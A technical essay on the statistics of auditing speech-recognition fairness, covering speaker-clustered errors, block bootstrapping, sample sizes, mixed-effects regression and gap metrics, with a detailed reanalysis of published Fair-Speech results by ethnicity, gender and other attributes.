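Recordings by the same person are not independent evidence, which was Herron and colleagues' objection to the Sonos analysis. Forty-five recordings from one person tell an auditor much less about a group than one recording from each of 45 people. If every speaker makes m recordings, and the errors in two recordings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is larger than it would be for independent recordings by a factor of

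1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The standard deviations assumed earlier for Fair-Speech and Sonos were 15 points between speakers and 30 points between one person's recordings, which gives ρ = 15² / (15² + 30²) = 0.2. With 45 recordings per speaker, the factor is 1 + 44 × 0.2 = 9.8, so the true standard error is √9.8 ≈ 3.1 times the one an auditor would get by treating recordings as independent.

The same mistake can occur in the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty. A program draws recordings at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until it has a sample as large as the original. It calculates the gap in that sample and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such datasets.

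A bootstrap that draws single recordings can badly understate uncertainty when recordings from the same speaker are correlated. In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) simulated 3,000 recordings in blocks of 30, with a correlation of 0.4 within each block, as if 100 people had each made 30 recordings. Drawing single recordings produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 41% of the time. Drawing whole blocks produced intervals that were 3.5 times as wide and contained it 96% of the time. On real recordings of meetings, drawing blocks raised the standard error from 0.067 to 0.153 points. Liu and Peng were comparing two systems, but the same reasoning applies to comparing two groups of speakers, so the bootstrap should draw speakers and include all of each speaker's recordings.

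Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with the same word error rate and 5,000 recordings each, then compared them using the ordinary bootstrap, which ignores the fact that many recordings come from the same speaker. The test should have wrongly found a significant gap in 5% of trials. It did so in 14.9% when the recordings came from 500 speakers per group, and in 42.6% when they came from 100.

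Auditors still resample single recordings instead of speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* does this, so its confidence intervals for Fair-Speech, which has about 45 recordings per speaker, are probably much too narrow. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* instead shuffles accent labels among speakers and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly in General American voices and 88.1% in Mandarin-accented ones, and fewer than one in a thousand shuffles produced an accent gap that large.

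All of this requires knowing who made each recording. When a dataset lacks this information, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) proposes estimating the blocks of related recordings from the data and then resampling those blocks. If this method fails to link recordings by the same person, the confidence intervals will again be too narrow.

### How many speakers an audit needs

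For two groups of n speakers each, the standard error of the difference simplifies to σ√(2/n), where σ is again the standard deviation of WER between speakers. To detect a true gap of δ reliably, the gap has to be large compared with that error, which leads to the formula in Herron and colleagues' paper:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here z_α depends on how often the auditor is willing to report a gap that does not exist, and z_β on how often the auditor wants to find one that does. With the usual choices of 5% and 80%, z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction, and z_β is 0.84. For a one-sided test, which looks only in a direction chosen in advance, z_α is 1.64. The table assumes σ is 0.15, or 15 points.

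| True gap | Speakers per group, two-sided | Speakers per group, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 28 |
| 5 points | 141 | 111 |
| 3 points | 392 | 309 |
| 1 point | 3,532 | 2,782 |

Herron and colleagues specify a one-sided test, but their figure of about 35 speakers is for a two-sided test. The two-sided figure is safer because an auditor can easily be wrong about which group will do worse. They also call σ a variance, though the formula needs the standard deviation.

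Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of speakers needed, so few existing datasets have enough speakers to detect a 3-point gap between small groups. Fewer speakers are needed as software improves, if speakers' WERs also move closer together. With a σ of 6 points instead of 15, an auditor could detect a 3-point gap with about 63 speakers per group.

More recordings per speaker cannot make up for too few speakers, as the comparison of Fair-Speech and Sonos showed. If one person's recordings have a standard deviation of τ around that person's average, m recordings each change the formula to

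n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × (σ² + τ² / m) / δ²

To detect a gap of 10 points when σ = 15 and τ = 30 points, an auditor needs 177 speakers per group if each makes one recording, 49 if each makes ten, and 38 if each makes 45. Even with unlimited recordings per speaker, the auditor would still need 35 speakers per group.

### A regression with a term for each speaker

Groups usually differ in more than one way, and speakers rarely contribute equally. Liu and colleagues proposed handling both problems with a mixed-effects Poisson regression. A Poisson distribution describes counts, in this case the number of errors C in recording j by speaker i. The model sets the expected count λ as follows:

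C_ij ~ Poisson(λ_ij)

log λ_ij = log N_ij + μ_g(i) + r_i + θ · x_ij

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| log N_ij | The number of words in the correct transcript, called the offset. Twice as many words should produce twice as many errors. |
| μ_g(i) | The effect of the speaker's group, such as an accent or ethnicity. |
| r_i | The effect of the individual speaker, which the model treats as a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. |
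| θ · x_ij | The effects of covariates, meaning other recorded attributes such as age or background noise. |

Because the model adds its terms on a logarithmic scale, each term multiplies the expected number of errors. Suppose a group's μ corresponds to 0.05 errors per word and the covariates are zero. A ten-word recording should then contain 0.5 errors on average. For a speaker whose r is 0.4, the expected number rises by a factor of e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, to 0.75.

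The main result is the ratio exp(μ_A − μ_B). A ratio of 1.4 means that the model predicts 40% more errors per word in group A than in group B for speakers with the same covariates and individual effect. The raw ratio of the groups' measured WERs also reflects any differences in age or noise and, if the WERs are pooled, gives the most weight to the people who recorded the most.

The raw ratio and the regression's ratio can also differ when neither of those problems is present. Suppose nine of the ten speakers in group A have a WER of 5% and the tenth has 50%, while everyone in group B has 5%. The raw ratio of the speaker averages is 9.5 / 5 = 1.9. If every speaker recorded a lot of speech, the regression would give about 1.3, because it works on a logarithmic scale, where one very high value has less influence. The regression describes typical speakers well, but an auditor who reported only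 its ratio would understate how badly the system performs for the tenth speaker.

Liu and colleagues applied both methods to LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings with two test sets. The table gives the men's WER divided by the women's, with 95% intervals.

| Test set | Speakers | Ordinary bootstrap | Regression with speaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) |
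| Other | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |

The ordinary bootstrap shows the same software performing significantly better for men on one test set and significantly worse for them on the other. The regression gives similar ratios, but both of its intervals include 1.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, refines the model by using a Poisson distribution for insertions and a binomial one for deletions and substitutions, because a ten-word sentence can have at most ten words deleted or substituted but any number inserted. Liu also adds covariates that summarise the content of each sentence, in case one group read harder texts. For Qwen2-Audio on the "other" test set, the ratio of men's to women's WER fell from 1.16 to 1.13 when the statistical model included a speaker effect, and to 1.02 when it also included sentence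 content.

Liu concludes that differences between individual speakers and sentences explain the apparent gaps more than gender does. That conclusion is slightly too strong for 33 speakers, because the last interval runs from 0.81 to 1.29, so men could still have anywhere from 19% fewer errors than women to 29% more. An audit with few speakers will often find no significant gap even when one exists. Adjusting for content is also appropriate only when the question is about pronunciation, because differences in wording also affect how well the system serves a group.

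### Absolute gap, relative gap and ratio

Auditors must also decide how to express a gap. Veliche and colleagues tested two of Meta's models on three income groups in Fair-Speech. The second model was larger and was trained on far more data.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| WER, up to $50,000 | 8.67% | 4.95% |
| WER, $50,000 to $100,000 | 10.13% | 4.54% |
| WER, over $100,000 | 6.99% | 3.07% |
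| Absolute gap (highest minus lowest) | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Relative gap (absolute gap ÷ highest) | 31% | 38% |
| Relative gap (absolute gap ÷ lowest) | 45% | 61% |
| Max/min ratio (highest ÷ lowest) | 1.45 | 1.61 |

WER fell for every group and the absolute gap shrank, but both relative gaps and the ratio grew. These relative measures grow whenever the best-served group improves by a larger proportion than the worst-served one. The effect can be large. Among the models in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, the max/min ratio between ethnic groups is 1.58 for the least accurate model and 3.03 for the most accurate, although the most accurate model has a far lower WER for every group.

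*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* prefers the ratio because it does not depend on the overall level of error. But this means the ratio can improve when transcription gets worse. When the researchers silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine models because everyone's transcripts were bad.

The ratio also depends on whether errors or successes are counted. If accuracy is 100% minus WER, the smaller model's accuracy was 93.0% for the best-served income group and 89.9% for the worst-served, a ratio of 1.03. The larger model's ratio was 1.02, so the gap narrowed by this measure.

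The absolute gap is probably closest to what matters to users, since it gives the number of extra corrections in a hundred-word message. A ratio is more useful to a developer checking whether an improvement has reached everyone in proportion. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* sensibly recommends reporting each group's WER together with a relative measure. Readers can then calculate whichever gap they prefer and catch mistakes. For example, Veliche and colleagues report a relative gap of 46.8% between native and non-native speakers for one Whisper model, but their WERs of 6.11% and 3.78% give 38.1%.

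### Why the ratio grows with many small groups

The max/min ratio uses only the highest and lowest WER, which are often the ones most affected by chance. Suppose an audit has 600 speakers and the software is equally accurate for every group, with a true WER of 10% and a standard deviation between speakers of 10 percentage points. The auditor would typically find these ratios.

| Number of groups | Speakers per group | Typical max/min ratio |
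|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 86 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 30 | 2.0 |

With 20 groups, the worst-served group would appear to have twice the WER of the best-served, even though the software treats them all alike. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022, *De-biasing "bias" measurement*) found the same upward bias in simulations of all six summary measures they examined, including the absolute gap. An auditor may therefore find a larger ratio for first language than for gender merely because first language has more categories.

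The highest ratio in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, 15.05, is a likely example. It comes from Whisper small's results across 21 first languages in Fair-Speech, where WER was 14.3% for French speakers and 1.0% for Filipino speakers. The paper includes any language with at least 50 recordings, and two people could supply that many.

Lum and colleagues suggest measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance explains. For K groups with average WERs Y_k and standard errors s_k, the corrected variance is

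V = Σ (Y_k − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) − Σ s_k² / K

In the example with 20 groups, each standard error is 10 / √30 = 1.83 points. The groups' averages would have a variance of about 3.3 and the subtracted term is also 3.3, so V is about zero, as it should be. For a speech audit, the standard errors must be calculated across speakers rather than recordings.

A bootstrap interval for V needs a larger correction, because resampling adds a second round of chance variation. In Lum and colleagues' simulations of 100 equally well-served groups, 95% intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value of zero. When they roughly doubled the amount subtracted in each bootstrap sample, more than 99% of the intervals contained zero.

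### Combining attributes

Averages for men and for Black speakers can hide a problem that mainly affects Black men. Groups defined by several attributes at once are called intersectional. Herron and colleagues cite research on Dutch in which the gap between men and women was smallest among children, and the gap between regions was largest among children and teenagers. An audit of gender or region alone would have missed these differences by age.

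Combining attributes also helps control for confounders. If an auditor compares only people who share every other recorded attribute, such as women and men of the same age, ethnicity, income and first language, an imbalance in those attributes cannot cause a gap in error rates between the groups. Herron and colleagues call this conditioning.

Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of speakers in each group. Fair-Speech has two genders, four age bands, seven ethnicities and three income bands. With first language reduced to English or other, that makes 2 × 4 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 336 combinations for 593 people, fewer than two per combination. Many combinations must be empty, and hardly any can reach 35 speakers. Searching the rest for the worst-served group again risks picking out an extreme result that arose by chance. Herron and colleagues warn that a very large gap needs few speakers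 to count as significant, so a small group can easily appear worst served because two of its members happened to be recognised badly. Merging categories or leaving out attributes that seem not to matter keeps the groups larger.

Regression needs fewer speakers because it estimates one effect per attribute from the whole dataset. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave two groups the same underlying WER but added a confounder that raised errors by about 11%. It affected 70% of the recordings in one group and 30% in the other. A simple comparison wrongly found a significant gap in 29.8% of trials, compared with 5.4% for a regression that included the confounder. When the confounder affected 90% and 10% of the recordings, the figures were 83.3% and 5.1%. But estimating one effect per attribute assumes that being male, for example, multiplies errors by the same factor in every ethnic group.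 Testing that assumption requires enough men and women in each ethnic group, so having too few speakers is again a problem.

Some attributes that affect errors are part of the disadvantage being measured, rather than confounders. Mei and colleagues found that aphasia added 6.6 points to WER after they controlled for background noise, pauses and several other attributes. Long pauses are common in aphasia and raise WER, so controlling for them removes part of the disadvantage. The 6.6-point figure compares people with aphasia with others who pause equally often, which helps to explain the errors but understates how much worse the service is for people with aphasia.

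Mei and colleagues also divided the speakers by type of aphasia. The average WER was 7% without aphasia, 12% for anomic aphasia, the mildest type, and 31% for global aphasia, the most severe. Only 12 people had global aphasia, but with a σ of 15 points, the sample-size formula requires only about seven people per group to detect the 24-point gap between them and speakers without aphasia. The type of aphasia also affected how the systems ranked, with OpenAI's Whisper third of six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia.

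### Should an auditor drop outlier speakers?

In a small group, one person can distort the average. If 16 speakers have a WER of 10% and one has 110%, the group averages 15.9%. Herron and colleagues think that such extreme values probably reflect something specific to the individual. In their analysis, they remove every speaker whose WER is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

This rule can remove the very people an audit exists to find. Suppose the software has a WER of 8% for most members of a group and 80% for a fraction p of them. The z-score of the badly served members is then

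z = √((1 − p) / p)

which exceeds 3 whenever p is below a tenth. If 5 of 100 speakers have a WER of 80%, the group averages 11.6%. The rule drops all five and the average falls to 8%, the same as for a group in which nobody has trouble. If 15 of 100 have a WER of 80%, their z-score is only 2.4 and the rule keeps them. It therefore hides serious failures precisely when they are uncommon. In groups of ten or fewer, where one person distorts the average most, no speaker's z-score within the group can exceed 3, so the rule never removes anyone.

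Extreme values can also be real faults of the software. Whisper sometimes hallucinates, writing words nobody said. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 such transcripts by hand, and 53 of them were of speech by people with aphasia. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports a WER of 19.0% for Whisper large-v3 on 511 Common Voice clips with an Indian accent. The 95% interval is wide, from 9.5% to 43.5%, because the model repeated a phrase over and over in a few clips. Dropping these clips would make the average more stable, but the average would no longer reflect the transcripts users receive.

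Some outliers should be removed from the audit, such as a recording in the wrong language or one paired with another sentence's transcript. An auditor can listen to the recordings with the highest WER and remove only those with a fault unrelated to the software. The recordings with the lowest WER need the same check, or the removals will lower WER more for the groups with more errors. It seems best to report the average with and without the remaining outliers, along with the median, to describe the typical group member, and the share of speakers whose WER is above, say, 50%, to show how many people the software fails.

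### What counts as an error

Before counting errors, auditors usually normalise the correct transcript and the software's output so that differences in style do not count as errors. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* uses the normaliser that OpenAI published with Whisper, which removes capitals and punctuation, treats "six" and "6" as the same and expands "she'll" to "she will". According to Mei and colleagues, OpenAI based the normaliser on the cleaning steps in Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 audit.

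Such rules can affect fairness when groups differ in how often they use informal or dialect forms. If a speaker says "gonna" and the software writes "going to", a strict comparison counts one substitution and one insertion. If one group says "gonna" three times in every hundred words and another says it once, strict scoring adds 6 points to the first group's WER and 2 to the second's, a 4-point gap that a normaliser could remove. Removing it is right for voice commands, because the two forms mean the same thing, but a linguist or a court that needs the speaker's exact words may want the errors counted.

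Hesitations raise the same question. In an example from Mei and colleagues, a man with aphasia starts a word several times, says "um" and repeats himself, using 15 words and fragments in all. The fully cleaned version is "He wanted to, they were having a ball". Software that returns these eight words has a WER of zero against the cleaned transcript but 47% (7/15) against the verbatim one.

Mei and colleagues scored all six systems with five levels of cleaning, from verbatim to a version without fillers, word fragments or repetitions. For the speakers with aphasia, average WERs stayed within 2 points of each other, but Whisper went from significantly better than Amazon's system with minimal cleaning to significantly worse with the most extensive. The systems date from October 2023, so their ranking is out of date. The gap between people with and without aphasia was several times larger than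 the effect of cleaning, so it is a much safer finding than the order of the systems.

The researchers also asked people with aphasia which version of the transcripts they preferred. All six who answered chose the most thoroughly cleaned one, which they felt best reflected what they had meant to say. Some also thought less cleaned transcripts could be useful in speech therapy as a record of progress. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, and speakers of a dialect might prefer the least cleaned version, since removing their grammar changes what they chose to say.

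Because Fair-Speech's transcripts are verbatim, an auditor can score software against them before and after normalisation. If normalisation shrinks a gap between groups considerably, much of the gap came from writing conventions. If the gap barely changes, the software is probably getting the words wrong. Normalisation cannot correct errors in the human transcripts, which are a particular risk for speech that human transcribers also find difficult, as Amazon's transcribers did with speech from its worst-served postcodes.

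## One dataset, several conclusions: Fair-Speech analysed again

Several teams have analysed Fair-Speech, so it shows on real recordings how far an audit's conclusions depend on the analysis. Veliche and colleagues published the first results in 2024. For OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, the groups with the lowest and highest word error rates (WER) were:

| Attribute | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|
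| Ethnicity | Asian, 3.70% | Black, 9.52% |
| Gender | Women, 3.86% | Men, 7.91% |
| First language | Other than English, 3.78% | English, 6.11% |
| Age | 46–65, 3.65% | 31–45, 7.48% |
| Income | Over $100,000, 3.62% | $50,000 to $100,000, 6.38% |

White speakers had a WER of 3.96%. It would be hasty to conclude from the error rates that Whisper makes more than twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, twice as many for men as for women, and more for native speakers of English than for people who learned it later. A developer who drew these conclusions might look for more recordings of men and of native speakers.

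The gender gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed earlier, the gap of 4.1 points is more than three standard errors. The gap between native and non-native speakers is only about 1.5 standard errors. But even a gap too large to be due to chance can come from the mix of people in each group.

### One group behind several gaps

Suppose that 150 of the 180 Black speakers are men, that the WER is 9.5% for every Black speaker and 4% for everyone else, and that gender has no effect at all. Fair-Speech has 272 men and 321 women, so their averages are

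men: (150 × 9.5 + 122 × 4) / 272 = 7.0%

women: (30 × 9.5 + 291 × 4) / 321 = 4.5%

The ethnic mix alone produces a gap of 2.5 points, about three-fifths of the real one.

The 150-to-30 split is an assumption, because Veliche and colleagues show the true split only in a chart, but it seems to be close. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, has a preview of 100 Fair-Speech recordings with their labels. Black speakers made 40 of them, and men made 32 of those. In another Hugging Face preview, men made 20 of the 24 recordings by Black speakers. Together, the previews suggest that Black speakers are over-represented in every group that did worst in 2024.

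| Group with the highest WER | Share of all recordings | Share of the 64 previewed recordings by Black speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 46% | 81% |
| Aged 31–45 | 48% | 66% |
| Income of $50,000 to $100,000 | 37% | 59% |
| English as first language | 81% | 100% |

These are shares of recordings, not of people, and 64 recordings are a small sample. Still, a high error rate for one group could produce all four of the other gaps. For first language, this explanation closely matches the measured rates. If all 180 Black speakers are native speakers with an error rate of 9.5%, and everyone else has a rate of 4%, the average for the 482 native speakers is (180 × 9.5 + 302 × 4) / 482 = 6.1%, and the average for the others is 4%. Veliche and colleagues measured 6.11% and 3.78%.

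The ethnic mix leaves about 1.5 points of the gender gap unexplained. With the assumed split, at least two quite different situations fit the published averages for men, women and Black speakers to within about half a point.

| | Black men | Black women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men do worse in every ethnic group | 10.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Only Black men do worse | 11.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

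In the first situation, a developer should investigate men's speech in general. In the second, the system recognises Black women's speech as well as anyone's, and "Black speakers have a higher WER" is true only because most of the Black speakers are men. An auditor cannot tell the two situations apart from averages for one attribute at a time, and needs the WER for each combination of gender and ethnicity, which Veliche and colleagues do not report.

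### When the regression contradicts the raw figures

Veliche and colleagues recognised that raw gaps can mislead, so they also used the mixed-effects Poisson regression that Liu and colleagues had proposed. They applied it to one of Meta's own models, trained on more than 2 million hours of social media videos, mostly with machine-generated transcripts. Some of the regression's ratios differ greatly from the raw ones.

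| Comparison | Ratio of raw WERs | Ratio from the regression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Men to women | 1.51 | 1.39 (1.26–1.53) |
| White to Black speakers | 0.82 | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Hispanic to Black speakers | 1.04 | 0.54 (0.47–0.62) |
| Middle to low income | 0.92 | 1.20 (1.08–1.33) |
| Non-native to native speakers | 1.01 | 0.82 (0.71–0.94) |

White speakers have 18% fewer errors per word than Black speakers in the raw figures, but about 50% fewer in the regression. Hispanic speakers have the highest raw WER of any ethnic group (5.09%, against 4.90% for Black speakers), but the regression puts them far below Black speakers. It also reverses the order of the two lower income groups. Veliche and colleagues do not explain these discrepancies.

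The regression's logarithmic scale could be part of the reason, because it would reduce the influence of a few white and Hispanic speakers with very high WERs. Unequal numbers of recordings per speaker are a less likely reason, because the average is about 45 in every ethnic group.

There may also be a mistake in the raw figures. Averaging the groups' WERs, weighted by their numbers of recordings, should give roughly the same overall WER whichever attribute defines the groups. For this model the average is 4.7% by gender, age, income or first language, but 4.4% by ethnicity, which is 6% lower. For the other three models that Veliche and colleagues tested, the average by ethnicity is only 1–2% lower than the rest, which could easily be because some groups made longer recordings. So at least one of this model's ethnicity figures is probably too low. If only the figure for Black speakers is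 wrong, the correct value would be about 5.8% and the raw white-to-Black ratio 0.69, which is closer to the regression's 0.51 but still well above it.

The regression's ratio of high to low income also looks wrong. The paper gives 1.14, but ratios from a single regression should multiply. The ratio of middle to low income is 1.20 and that of high to middle income is 0.72, so the ratio of high to low income should be 1.20 × 0.72 = 0.86. The published figure is probably the ratio of low to high income, since 1 / 1.14 = 0.88, which is close to 0.86. The ethnicity ratios do multiply correctly, which makes the result for Black and white speakers more credible.

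The regression does not settle the question of gender. Veliche and colleagues say that they take confounders into account, but the model they describe contains one attribute at a time and an effect for each speaker. It therefore corrects for differences between individuals, not for the fact that more of the men are Black. In the regression's own results, speakers who are not Black have on average 0.585 times the errors of Black speakers, when averaged on the logarithmic scale. With the assumed split, 55% of the men and 9% of the women are Black, a difference of 46 percentage points. If gender had no effect, the regression should then find a ratio of men to women of

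0.585^(−0.46) = 1.28

The reported ratio is 1.39, and its interval includes 1.28. For first language, 37% of native speakers and none of the others would be Black, so the expected ratio of non-native to native speakers is

0.585^0.37 = 0.82

This is exactly the reported ratio. Veliche and colleagues correctly describe both differences as statistically significant, and they attribute the gender difference to women's tendency to speak in a more standard way. Ethnicity could account for all of the second difference and most of the first.

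A leaderboard can spread this confusion. Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, use Fair-Speech and the same kind of regression to give each ASR model an overall fairness score, which they combine with its WER. If a score adds up gaps by gender, age, income and first language without separating them from ethnicity, it may penalise a model five times for one problem.

### Comparing speakers who differ in one attribute

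Herron and colleagues tried to separate the attributes directly. They tested three models with different training: Whisper medium, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to transcribe audiobooks, and XLS-R, a multilingual model trained to transcribe English on Common Voice. A gap that appears in all three is unlikely to be caused by a single training set.

Before comparing groups, Herron and colleagues removed outliers using the three-standard-deviation rule. They also dropped recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, in which the speech has less than ten times the power of the background noise. This filter suits a study of pronunciation, but not a study of how well speech recognition serves different groups, because they expect poorer speakers to have noisier recordings.

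Herron and colleagues first compared whole groups and found much the same pattern as in 2024. Men had about twice the WER of women, and people aged 31 to 45 had a higher WER than both younger and older speakers. They treat the age result as a warning sign because voices change little in middle age, so a large gap between neighbouring age bands suggests that the bands differ in something besides age.

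They then used conditioning, comparing only speakers who were alike in every recorded attribute but one. In each such comparison of men and women, for example, they calculated

relative error = 100 × (WER of the group − WER of all people in the comparison) / WER of all people in the comparison

If the men in one such comparison had a WER of 11%, the women 9% and everyone together 10%, the relative error would be +10% for the men and −10% for the women. Herron and colleagues repeated this calculation for the other combinations of attributes and tested whether the average relative error differed from zero.

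The effects of age and gender disappeared. Men did much worse than women in some combinations and much better in others. Only ethnicity still had a significant effect. Black speakers did worse than otherwise similar people, and white speakers did better.

Herron and colleagues then stopped separating people by gender, age and income, which left more speakers in each group. They divided the native speakers by ethnicity and compared them with non-native speakers. Black native speakers had a higher WER than every other group in all three models. The other native speakers did not consistently do worse than non-native speakers, so the puzzling result from 2024 came from the Black native speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* independently reaches the same explanation.

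Fair-Speech doesn't show that non-native speakers generally have no trouble with ASR. It includes only 111 of them, and they may speak English unusually well, since they signed up for paid work recording it. In the Sonos dataset, requests by non-native speakers failed more than twice as often as those by native speakers.

Matching also leaves few people in each group. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that the public version of Fair-Speech does not identify speakers. The study therefore treated each unique combination of labels as one person, which gave it 146 "speakers" instead of 593. A full combination thus contains about four people on average, far fewer than the 35 or so needed to detect a ten-point difference. Herron and colleagues rightly recommend averaging by speaker, but an outside auditor cannot do this properly without speaker identifiers.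 If the auditor averages by combination of labels instead, each average can cover several people, and the differences between individuals will look smaller than they are.

Herron and colleagues think they can reasonably rule out broad effects of gender, age and income. This seems right for large effects that apply to everyone, but a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed in such small groups, and so could one limited to a single ethnicity. If only Black men did worse, the gender gap among Black speakers could be large while the average gap over all combinations was small.

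The search for the worst-served combination gave a less trustworthy result. For Whisper, that combination was a group of Pacific Islanders, although Pacific Islanders as a whole did much better than Black speakers. Fair-Speech has only 22 Pacific Islanders, so two or three people with bad recordings could produce such a result.

### Nine models and 54 long recordings

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* tested nine models on Fair-Speech to find out whether adding a large language model makes ASR less fair. The researchers suspected it might, because language models learn mostly from standard written English and could "correct" other ways of speaking. The last five models in the table contain a large language model.

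| Model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 1.3 |
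| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 |

Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups with all nine models. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest WER for them (8.45%), but this was three times its WER for white speakers. The gap of 5.7 percentage points is almost the same as the 5.6 points for Whisper large-v2 in 2024. An auditor would therefore find Qwen less fair than Whisper by comparing ratios, but about equally fair by comparing absolute gaps.

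The ratio is also very sensitive to errors in the reference transcripts when WER is this low. An estimated 1.47% of the words in those transcripts are wrong. If these errors added 1.47 points to each group's WER, Qwen's true WERs would be 7.0% and 1.3%, and the ratio would be more than five.

The ratio for Whisper large-v3 is small because the WER for white speakers is 9.4%, compared with the 4.0% that Veliche and colleagues measured with large-v2. The WER for Black speakers is no better than the 9.5% they measured. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* nonetheless concludes that larger Whisper models narrow the gap, and reports that the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap for large-v3.

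A change in the model is probably not the reason, because both teams also tested Whisper small, and their results for white speakers differ just as much. A detail in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* suggests a cause. That study left out recordings longer than 30 seconds, so subtracting its counts from Meta's gives the number of long recordings in each group. (It also left out recordings under half a second, but the shortest in Fair-Speech lasts 1.36 seconds.)

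| Ethnicity | Recordings over 30 seconds | Share of the group's recordings | Whisper small, 2024 | Whisper small, 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27 | 0.48% | 4.5% | 10.5% | +6.0 |
| Native American | 16 | 0.35% | 5.3% | 9.7% | +4.4 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0.11% | 5.8% | 7.6% | +1.8 |
| Black | 8 | 0.10% | 17.0% | 18.6% | +1.6 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 0% | 8.0% | 9.5% | +1.5 |
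| Pacific Islander | 0 | 0% | 6.0% | 6.4% | +0.4 |
| Asian | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 4.6% | −0.3 |

The more long recordings a group has, the more its WER rose between the two tests. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and longer recordings need extra steps. If the 2026 test skipped those steps, the software would have returned only part of each long recording, or nothing, and every missing word would count as a deletion.

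This probably does not explain the whole increase. Long recordings are four to nine times the average length, so losing all 27 would add about two to four points to the WER for white speakers, or more if people spoke faster in them. But the confidence interval for white speakers runs from 8.2% to 10.6% for Whisper large-v3, compared with 2.6% to 3.1% for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which also suggests that a few recordings contain many of the errors.

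The age results show the same contradiction. With Whisper small, people aged 46 to 65 had the lowest WER in 2024 (5.1%) and nearly the highest in 2026 (12.8%). *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* describes an interaction between age and model type, because the same age group does best with the Qwen models. A problem with long recordings would be a simpler explanation. The researchers could check by rescoring all nine models without the 54 recordings (0.2% of the dataset).

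The main conclusion, that large language models do not widen the racial gap, still seems to hold. In the 2024 figures, the ratio between Black and white speakers was 3.8 for Whisper small and 2.4 for Whisper large-v2. The ratios for the five models with a large language model range from 1.3 to 3.7.

### Did everyone read the same sentences?

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* wrongly assumes that all Fair-Speech speakers read the same prompted sentences. Meta describes the commands as "unscripted", and the previews on Hugging Face confirm it. Some short commands recur, such as "hey facebook take a photo", but most recordings are worded differently. One speaker asks how many albums Iron Maiden released, and another reports a power cut.

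The error does not affect the WERs, which are still highest for Black speakers in all nine models. But it weakens the inference that these speakers' pronunciation, rather than their words, is responsible. Unusual vocabulary seems an unlikely cause, as Herron and colleagues found, but grammar could matter. One Black speaker in the previews says "i running late because i somehow busy in office today". Software that inserts "am" twice makes two errors in ten words, a WER of 20%, even if it recognises every sound correctly.

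The paper's explanation of the gender gap rests on the same premise. Its models have almost equal WERs for men and women on Common Voice, but on Fair-Speech men's WERs are 1.3 to 2.4 times as high as women's. The researchers suggest that identical sentences in Fair-Speech reveal an acoustic difference that varied sentences in Common Voice hide. This explanation fails because the sentences were not identical. The ethnic mix explains the gap better. For Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the assumed split of Black men and women would produce a gap of about 2.5 points even if gender had no effect, compared with the measured gap of 3.7 points.

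Free wording is an advantage for the question about language models, because the error rates include any "corrections" a model makes to speakers' nonstandard grammar. The test could not have shown these corrections if everyone had read the same standard sentences.

### Which findings survive?

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* connects Whisper's encoder, the part that processes sound, to a large language model, then removes layers from the encoder so that it needs less computation. Black speakers had the highest WER with all three encoder sizes tested and at every stage of removal.

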